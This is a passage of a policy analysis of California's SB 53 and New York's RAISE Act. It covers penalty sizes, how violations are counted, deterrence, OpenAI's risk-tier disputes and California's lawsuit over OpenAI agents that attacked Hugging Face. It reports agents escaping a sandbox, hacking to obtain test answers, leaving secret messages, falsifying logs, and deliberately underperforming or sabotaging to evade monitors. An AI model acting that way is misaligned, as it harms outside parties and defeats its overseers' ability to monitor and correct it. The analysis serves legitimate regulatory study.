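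In the same month, the Legislature passed SB 763, which avoids this problem. It raised the civil penalty for companies that break state antitrust law from $250,000 to $1 million, but allows fines above that limit, up to the financial loss a violation causes (Gibson Dunn, *California State Legislature Approves Increased Penalties for Antitrust Violations*, 2025). SB 53 has no such provision. One based on losses would add little to the fine for a skipped test that happened to hurt nobody, so a provision based on the company's gain would fit better.

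### Counting violations

The fine could still be large if one episode counted as many violations, because SB 53 does not define a violation. For example, if a developer released five models in a year and each transparency report lacked the required summary of risk assessments for 90 days, it is unclear whether that would count as one violation, five, or one per report per day.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum fine |
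|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model | 5 | $5 million |
| Each model, for each of the three kinds of catastrophic risk | 15 | $15 million |
| Each model, for each day | 450 | $450 million |

Counting violations by model fits the wording best. The penalty is for failing to publish "a compliant document", and developers must publish one for every new model. The case for counting each of the three kinds of risk separately looks weak, because they appear only in a definition and one report can cover them all.

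Counting by day is harder to rule out. California's legislators can specify a unit when they want one, as the State Senate did in its version of SB 294, a bill about informing workers of their rights, which set a penalty of up to $500 "per employee for each violation" (California State Senate, 2025). SB 53 has no similar wording about days, but courts must interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and it sets no overall limit on penalties. SB 1047 capped penalties for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters.

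California courts have counted violations broadly under the state's consumer protection laws, which allow up to $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state Supreme Court counted one violation per customer lied to, regardless of how many false statements each customer heard. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeal court treated a false newspaper advertisement as at least one violation, with more for the people who read it or responded. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the trial judge counted violations by the day and fined the retailer about $6.8 million for misleading price comparisons, and the appeal court upheld the total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), another appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive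 communication.

These cases help the Attorney General most with false statements, because a misleading safety claim on a website resembles a misleading advertisement and may deceive new readers each day. A missing report, by contrast, is a single prolonged omission.

The size of the SB 53 fine also makes a judge less likely to count this way. Courts multiplied $2,500 by thousands because a single fine of that size would have been trivial. If 10,000 people read a false safety statement, counting by reader would allow a fine of $10 billion. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably prevent that. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the state Supreme Court struck down a $17,300 penalty against a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities, calculated at $100 a day for 173 days. But courts also consider a defendant's ability to pay, which would help the state against a company worth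 hundreds of billions of dollars.

A judge can also offset a high count with a low penalty per violation, because SB 53 ties the amount to severity. If 450 violations are penalized at $10,000 each, the total is $4.5 million, less than the total for five violations at the $1 million maximum. The number of violations (n) and the penalty for each (F) in the deterrence condition therefore aren't independent, and a company's lawyers will expect the judge to start from a total that seems reasonable.

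The number of violations matters most when a developer skips tests it promised in its framework. If it skips three tests, saves two weeks, and declares in its transparency report that it followed the framework, the state could plausibly claim five violations: three broken commitments, one false statement and one non-compliant document. The maximum penalty would then be $5 million, about a tenth of the low estimate of what the two weeks were worth. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of paying, the state would need to claim more than 192 violations at the maximum for the expected penalty to exceed the low estimate, and more than 1,600 to exceed the middle one.

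The Attorney General might win a larger penalty under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. That law allows up to $2,500 per violation and lets a court order the company to stop. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. The company would reply that the Legislature chose a specific penalty for these failures, and the state would point to the provision in SB 53 that preserves other remedies. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have settled how to count SB 53 violations, although the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and California had sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

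### How the state would find out

Anyone can see that a transparency report is missing, so p for that violation depends mainly on whether the Attorney General sues. A skipped test is much harder to detect. The final law dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, and the state has no express right to read the redacted parts.

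Incident reports will provide less information than their name suggests. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and nobody is hurt, the theft alone does not require a report.

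Employees are therefore the most likely source of evidence that a developer has broken its framework. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger. These employees need only reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, which makes it harder for those directors and officers to claim later that they did not know about a problem.

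The September amendments removed contractors from this protection and limited it to staff in safety roles. Those employees are protected when they report any violation of SB 53, including a skipped test that has hurt nobody. A later San Francisco Public Press article therefore overstates the gap when it argues that they are protected only after harm occurs or if they can predict a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. Contractors, who may well be running the tests, remain unprotected, as do employees outside the safety team who report a danger that breaks no law.

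The state must also investigate possible violations. According to a September 2025 floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year, equal to two maximum fines, and said it could not absorb the cost. The department made that estimate when it was also due to receive the incident reports. Those now go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the department may need less.

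### The case for a small fine

SB 53's supporters mostly defend it as a disclosure law. Wiener called it "very light touch" at the September hearing. Billen said that companies had already promised to test their models and be open about it, and that this would be the first law to hold them to those promises. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that the transparency duties were "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators decide what to regulate later.

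On this view, most of the penalty comes from other people's reactions. Let R be the profit a company loses when customers, investors or staff learn of a violation. For a single violation, the deterrence condition becomes

p × (F + R) > G.

With p at one in four and F at $1 million, a company that gains $48 million by skipping two weeks of tests is deterred if R is above $191 million. For Anthropic, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue at its October run rate. In the middle case, R must exceed $1.6 billion, or about 2%. The fine contributes almost nothing to the total in either case. A scandal could plausibly cost a company that much, particularly while it is selling shares, but there is little evidence that customers leave over a broken safety promise.

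The penalty mainly gives the Attorney General a reason to go to court, where a judge can establish in public what the company did. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who criticised other parts of the law as too weak, thought that even a low fine sends a message, and that companies would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty. She is probably right about the documents the law requires, because no large developer gains an advantage by staying silent if all of them must publish. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the bill, warning that without it developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

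The defence is weaker for the promises themselves. Detailed commitments create more ways for a company to break the law than vague ones do, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vagueness. A company can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore drop an inconvenient test, release the model and publish the revised framework a few weeks later. Its transparency report would still have to summarise the assessments it did carry out, and a careful reader might notice that one was missing. Rivals could also loosen their own frameworks after reading the new one.

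## The allegation that OpenAI's 2026 releases broke SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's safety plan, published in May, sorts dangers into four categories and rates models in risk tiers from one to three. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three releases came with a risk tier in any category, Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

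OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In those cards, OpenAI rates models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its safety work. According to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that people will become unable to direct a model or shut it down.

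### What OpenAI promised

In its May plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to give every new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI defines tiers for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines none for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and suggests that monitoring after release suits that risk better. Manipulation is not one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53, and is in the plan because OpenAI also uses the document to meet an EU code of practice.

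OpenAI never expressly promises to publish a tier. But it writes that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risks, and that it records its assessment results in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report. So if OpenAI gave Astra a loss-of-control tier, that tier looks like a result that belongs in the public report. If it gave Astra no tier, it seems to have skipped the review it described, unless a tier was inappropriate or impracticable.

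### What the system cards contain

| Category | Tiers defined | Closest published information |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | GPT-5.6 rated High, Astra rated Critical |
| CBRN | Three | GPT-5.6 rated High for biological and chemical risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No rating |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | GPT-5.6 rated below High for AI self-improvement; tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring |

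Astra's missing tier matters little for cyber offence, because a reader can work it out. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra in almost the same terms and rates it Critical, the highest level in the older policy.

For loss of control, a Tier 2 model handles long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI reports that when testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it deliberately did badly on tests without being noticed and "sometimes" completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI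 also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI was supposed to judge whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably", and a reader of the card can't make that judgement for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Self-improvement is only one part of loss of control as OpenAI defines it. This is the strongest part of the allegation.

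### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for these safeguards at that rating. Nolan (2026) reports the company's defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this.

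Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought the wording was clear. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler thought so too. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The February dispute was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the legal position changed in May. OpenAI now names its May plan as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and reserves the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar split just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher writes that Anthropic's legal document defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, while its detailed promises stayed in a voluntary policy. Gallagher's employer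 is the accuser in these disputes, but OpenAI's own text supports the general point that companies can keep their most specific promises out of the document that a court can enforce.

These documents didn't set a high standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' plans against set criteria, and the median company got 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A plan that combined the best commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored only 39%.

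### Easy to detect, hard to enforce

The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing public documents, which costs almost nothing. It does this routinely and runs a website, Watchtower, that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, it also argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing transparency reports. The chance of detecting breaches of this type is close to 1.

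Watchdogs have much more trouble checking what happens inside a company. In February 2026, Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that more than doubled the score of Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that people had already been using an unannounced model, which may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it.

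In February, a representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's transparency and safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, the office had made no known public response to the September allegations. It is clearly willing to take OpenAI to court, since it sued the company in November over other conduct (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A case about missing tiers is less attractive because nobody can point to a victim and the state's lawyers would have to spend time on the meaning of "practicable".

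The state might have a stronger case if it relied on the risk summary required in every transparency report, since SB 53 covers loss of control. The statute itself requires this summary, so OpenAI can't weaken the duty through the wording of its own documents. The company could still argue that Astra's monitoring tests are such a summary. The state would also have to show that each model's training used more than 10^26 operations, and the training sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards give no figure.

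Suppose, as a guess, that the office sues over one in five such allegations, wins half of those cases, and keeps nine in ten of the penalties on appeal. Then p is 9%, and better detection could not raise it because detection is already certain.

### The maximum fine

If each release is one violation, the maximum fine is $3 million. Counting each of the four categories separately for each release gives 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million, or $9 million without harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI never defined tiers. OpenAI could also argue that the June preview and the July release were a single release, because the preview went to a small group of partners at the US government's request and the July release covered the same three models. If a court agreed, the maximum at one violation per release would be $2 million.

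OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion, so it takes in $12 million in about two hours. A court would probably impose less than the maximum, because the omission has caused no known harm. If p is 9%, the expected penalty is at most $270,000 for three violations and about $1.1 million for 12.

### What OpenAI could have gained

OpenAI had already tested the models for cyber and biological risks, so turning those ratings into tiers would have taken its staff a few hours. Even $270,000 should be enough to make a company publish the tiers if it cares only about profit and accepts these figures. Either OpenAI thought it was complying, or it saw almost no chance of a fine, or leaving out the tiers was worth more to it than a few hours of work, or it forgot the requirement.

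OpenAI could plausibly have left the tiers out of the June preview by oversight, since it came out within weeks of the new plan and used a familiar format. An oversight is much less plausible after the Midas Project's complaint. The change log for the Astra card shows that OpenAI revised it on 22 and 29 September, adding appendices on new products, and lists no added tiers. By then OpenAI was choosing to omit them, though lawyers might have advised against adding them because it could look like an admission.

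Saving time could have been worth far more to OpenAI than the fine. Scaled to its revenue, the low and middle estimates of the value of a head start are about $15 million and $129 million a week. If loss-of-control assessments would have delayed the three releases by more than about 12 hours in total, skipping them would have been profitable even at the low estimate and with 12 violations. But there is little sign that OpenAI skipped the testing. It tested whether Astra could evade its monitors, and compared its behaviour with GPT-5.6's in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A conclusion from these tests seems to be missing. Saving time is a better explanation for the February allegation, because building safeguards takes time and OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in coding.

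OpenAI may also have been reluctant to state a high tier for loss of control. It did rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but a high tier for loss of control would have been more awkward, coming two months after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and anyone suing over the attack would have quoted it. Forlini reports that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the plan contains no such list, so a high tier would not automatically have blocked the release. However, OpenAI requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases a model, and a high tier would have made that harder to argue. If a high tier had even a 0.1% chance of stopping a release worth $5 billion, the expected loss would be $5 million, more than the maximum fine for three violations.

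There is no direct evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but a similar pressure existed at Anthropic. Gallagher recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A company that assigns no tier doesn't have to make that declaration.

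The public evidence best fits a different reading of the duty, in which the ratings in the system cards are the assessment and the tiers are another way to describe it. When OpenAI announced the plan in May, months before anyone complained about missing tiers, it presented the plan as an explanation of how its existing practices meet new legal requirements. This reading works fairly well for cyber offence but badly for loss of control, where the older ratings cover only part of the risk. If OpenAI sincerely holds this view, a larger fine would have made its lawyers read the plan more carefully, but it might also have led them to write a vaguer one. A court ruling on what the plan requires would settle the question for every developer, even if the fine were small.

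The Attorney General, unlike the Midas Project, can demand OpenAI's internal records, which could show which explanation is right. If OpenAI's safety staff gave Astra a loss-of-control tier and someone removed it before publication, the omission was deliberate. If they never discussed a tier, OpenAI would have to explain why assigning one was not "appropriate and practicable".

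## California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Four months later, California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Those laws carry much smaller fines per violation than SB 53, but a court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could cost the company far more than the fines.

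OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could accurately measure how well they hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

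### From the attack to the lawsuit

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Other states acted before California did. A coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

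California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

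No court had ruled on these claims by early December. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to the news site Mission Local. This supports the claim that the company carried on after a warning, but it doesn't show why, since its engineers may have misread what they saw. To prove that the race incentive was to blame, the state would probably need internal messages showing that someone weighed a delay against the risk.

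OpenAI had something to gain by carrying on. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company tightened security around its tests after the attack, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Until then, OpenAI had saved that money and time while outsiders bore much of the risk. Bonta made this point when he announced the suit in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

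The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

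OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

OpenAI is right that other developers have the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or simply instruct the models to behave. Widespread carelessness is to be expected if every developer is under pressure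 to move quickly, but that does not excuse any of them.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, which rules out most of the law's categories of critical safety incident. The last amendments to the bill created this gap by narrowing some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

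The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. But SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it covers other deception only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED treats OpenAI's test as the kind of evaluation that the law excludes. This is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. If the state sued over a missing report, Snow's view would help OpenAI, though it would not bind the court.

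Bonta could try to enforce SB 53's duties to follow a published framework and avoid false statements, since his complaint includes similar accusations. But the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may not be part of its published framework, and SB 53 exempts false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption.

The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, and a breach of SB 53 would count as an unlawful one.

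Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. If a court agrees, it can order OpenAI to remove the danger, whether or not SB 53 required a report. OpenAI can respond that nuisance law is poorly suited to software experiments and that its new safeguards have already dealt with the danger.

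### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and compromising its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The Legislature's session was nearly over, and *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. No such amendment was known by early December.

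The request makes commercial sense for OpenAI, which has already had to pay for better safeguards. If the law forces rivals to install them too, OpenAI no longer falls behind by having them. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. Both can be true, because in the two-company example, a penalty that applies to both companies makes each of them safer and richer. A developer can therefore sincerely want a rule that also benefits it.

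Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the request doesn't mention a higher fine. But a monitoring duty could still have exposed OpenAI to much larger total fines. If SB 53 had required a report for each of the 80 losses of control, and OpenAI had reported none of them, the maximum total would have been $80 million.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's percentage-based fines would still have required proof that a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

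### Counting violations at $2,500 each

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, according to Xinhua. It has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group, so a violation that both committed would cost them $5,000 in total. The maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation is $1 million, 200 times as much.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
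|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action against Hugging Face | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each misled customer (illustrative) | 100,000 | $500 million |

Counting each of the 17,000 automated actions as a separate violation seems hard to justify, because the law prohibits bad business practices, and OpenAI's practice was running the insecure test that resulted in those actions. California courts have reached large totals mainly by counting misled people or deceptive messages, so the state's best chance of a large penalty is its claim that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

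The difficulty with that claim is showing how many people saw the statements. OpenAI has an enormous number of customers, but few are likely to have read a document about how it isolates its test systems. If the state could prove only 2,000 readers, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. A judge can also set a penalty below $2,500, as the court did in the Johnson & Johnson case.

A week's head start is worth $15 million to OpenAI at the low estimate and $129 million at the middle one. Even if OpenAI were certain to lose and pay in full, the state would have to prove 3,000 violations by both defendants for the penalties to match the low estimate, and 25,800 to match the middle one.

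The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company deciding whether to break the law, this changes the deterrence condition to

p × (F + G) > G,

because a company that loses the case pays the fine F and also hands back its gain G. Rearranged, the fine must exceed G × (1 − p) / p. If p is one in four, a fine of more than three times the gain is enough, compared with four times the gain when the company keeps its profits. Giving up the profits is never a sufficient deterrent by itself unless the company is certain to lose, since a company that sometimes gets away with it still comes out ahead on average.

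The state would also struggle to calculate the profits, because OpenAI did not sell the test that went wrong. It may have gained by finishing its next model sooner, but its accounts won't show how much of that model's revenue came from the weeks it saved on security.

### What an order on testing could cost

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. If a court halted some of OpenAI's testing until it installed better safeguards, and this delayed a release by two weeks, the delay would cost OpenAI $258 million at the middle estimate. If the new model would have made OpenAI's research 25% faster, the next model would also arrive about three days later, adding roughly $50 million. The total equals the maximum penalty for more than 60,000 violations by both defendants.

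An order on testing can cause both losses because it applies before OpenAI starts using a model internally. A lasting requirement could cost more than a single halt. If extra checks added one week to each of four releases a year, the cost would be $516 million a year under the middle estimate and $60 million under the low one.

These figures assume that the order requires something new. OpenAI has already built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. If a judge only orders it to keep these measures, the order will cost it little beyond legal fees and paperwork. The order would at least stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the safeguards when a rival gets close, which is when it has the most to gain from dropping them. The case could also take years, so OpenAI will give a possible order less weight unless the state asks for a temporary one and gets it.

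As in the two-company example, an order against OpenAI alone would help its rivals. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund brought with Public Citizen and two other groups, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It is dated four days before the state's suit and seeks an injunction but no fines. A suit against five companies is harder to win because the groups must show what each company did wrong, but an order that bound all five would leave none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

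In September, Wiener and other lawmakers sought the same result without going to court. According to a California State Senate press release, they called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint safety agreement, with outside verification, that would take effect while governments catch up.

Legal action over a test could discourage testing. OpenAI was checking for a dangerous ability, which frontier AI laws are meant to get developers to do. A company that fears a lawsuit could run fewer hacking tests or make them less realistic. To avoid this, a court order would have to set conditions for running such tests securely, and the state would have to make clear that it objects to the missing safeguards, not to the testing itself.

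### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he does not have over its rivals. He was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement that committed the company to security measures. These include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites reporting by Politico.

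A breach of the agreement could be easier to prove than nuisance, which requires the state to persuade a judge that careless testing interferes with the public's rights. For a breach, the state would only have to show that OpenAI broke a promise it made in the agreement, for example if the committee never reviewed the experimental models that escaped. The title of the November complaint does not refer to the agreement, so Bonta may be saving that claim for later.

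How much the agreement matters depends on what Bonta can do if OpenAI breaches it. If he could reopen the restructuring, that threat would outweigh any fine discussed here, because investors' stakes in the company depend on the restructuring. If he could only ask a court to enforce OpenAI's promises, the agreement would add little to the order he is already seeking.

### Whether the state can win a technical case

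The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, as many people as his department expected to need for all its work on SB 53. OpenAI can afford many more lawyers. The Criterion AI, a blog, reports that Bonta is "beefing up" his office's expertise through a new AI accountability programme, and that legislators were considering a bill to require such a programme. The blog gives few details of who works in the programme or what they know.

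The state needed little expertise to get this far, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators had already published accounts of the attack. It will need much more expertise to argue which safeguards would have been adequate, and to write an order that OpenAI can't formally satisfy while changing very little.

The office sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, which was quick by its own standards. It did not sue the genetic testing company 23andMe over a 2023 breach until 2026, according to Willkie's *California sues 23andMe for cybersecurity deficiencies linked to 2023 data breach* (2026). The office can move faster when the evidence is public. When users of xAI's Grok model spread sexual images of people who had not consented, Bonta announced an investigation and, in the same week, demanded that the company stop, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General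 Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

Four months is still a long time in this industry, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while Bonta's office was investigating. A lawsuit this slow cannot take away a two-week head start while the lead still matters, so it deters only companies that already expect to be sued.

The state's greatest weakness is that it depends on OpenAI for the facts. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 losses of control. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report therefore cannot establish what OpenAI knew and when, which the state must show to prove that the company knowingly took the risk. The lawsuit may help, because a judge can force OpenAI to hand over records it withheld when subpoenaed.

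Detection also depended heavily on luck. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the intrusion and announced it. Another group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it only months later, from Reuters. If an escaped agent does no visible damage, or its victim doesn't know where the attack came from, p may be close to zero unless the developer discloses the incident.

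The lawsuit could make developers less willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI gave Bonta's office the figure of 80 incidents, and the office put it in the complaint. Any rival that has kept a similar record secret has so far avoided such a suit. The state could apply Polinsky and Shavell's discount for self-reporting by seeking lower penalties for the 27 incidents that OpenAI made public than for the 50 or more that it did not.

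## New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge to state laws

From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers will have to obey New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) as well as SB 53. The two laws impose nearly the same duties, but New York allows higher fines for repeat violations and is setting up a permanent office to register developers and receive their reports. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws, and they could succeed before New York collects any fines.

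### The penalties

The RAISE Act's penalty section, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets the Attorney General sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million over a first violation and up to $3 million over each later one, depending on severity. The penalties cover the same four failures as California's law, from a missing document to a breach of the company's own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

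The Legislature originally passed much higher fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) still shows the earlier clause with the $10 million limit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced it. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). That explains the new $1 million limit but not the $3 million limit for repeat violations, since California has no higher limit for those. New York seems to have cut both original limits by 90%, which kept the threefold increase.

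The amendment also removed a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Removing the ban probably weakened the law more than lowering the fines did. Even a $10 million fine is far below $48 million, the low estimate of what a two-week head start is worth, whereas the ban would have given the state grounds to ask a court to stop a release.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and three contacts, and paid its share of the cost of oversight. Failing to file, or to correct false information, carries a separate fine of $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, an amount Anthropic receives in revenue within three minutes.

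This fine is still large enough for its purpose, because filing the form costs very little and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The new office can also impose the fine after a hearing, without waiting for the Attorney General to sue. A company that refuses to file has arguably failed to send a required document, which would expose it to the $1 million fine too.

### What the higher limit adds

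If a company commits n violations and the higher limit applies from the second one, the maximum fine in millions of dollars is

1 + 3 × (n − 1) = 3n − 2.

The law does not define a "subsequent" violation. The state can argue that the second violation in a single lawsuit qualifies. A company can reply that the higher limit is for those who ignore a warning, so it applies only after a court has found an earlier violation. The table shows what each reading would mean for a company that releases four models in a year.

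| Violations in the year | California | New York, higher limit from the second violation | New York, higher limit only after a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
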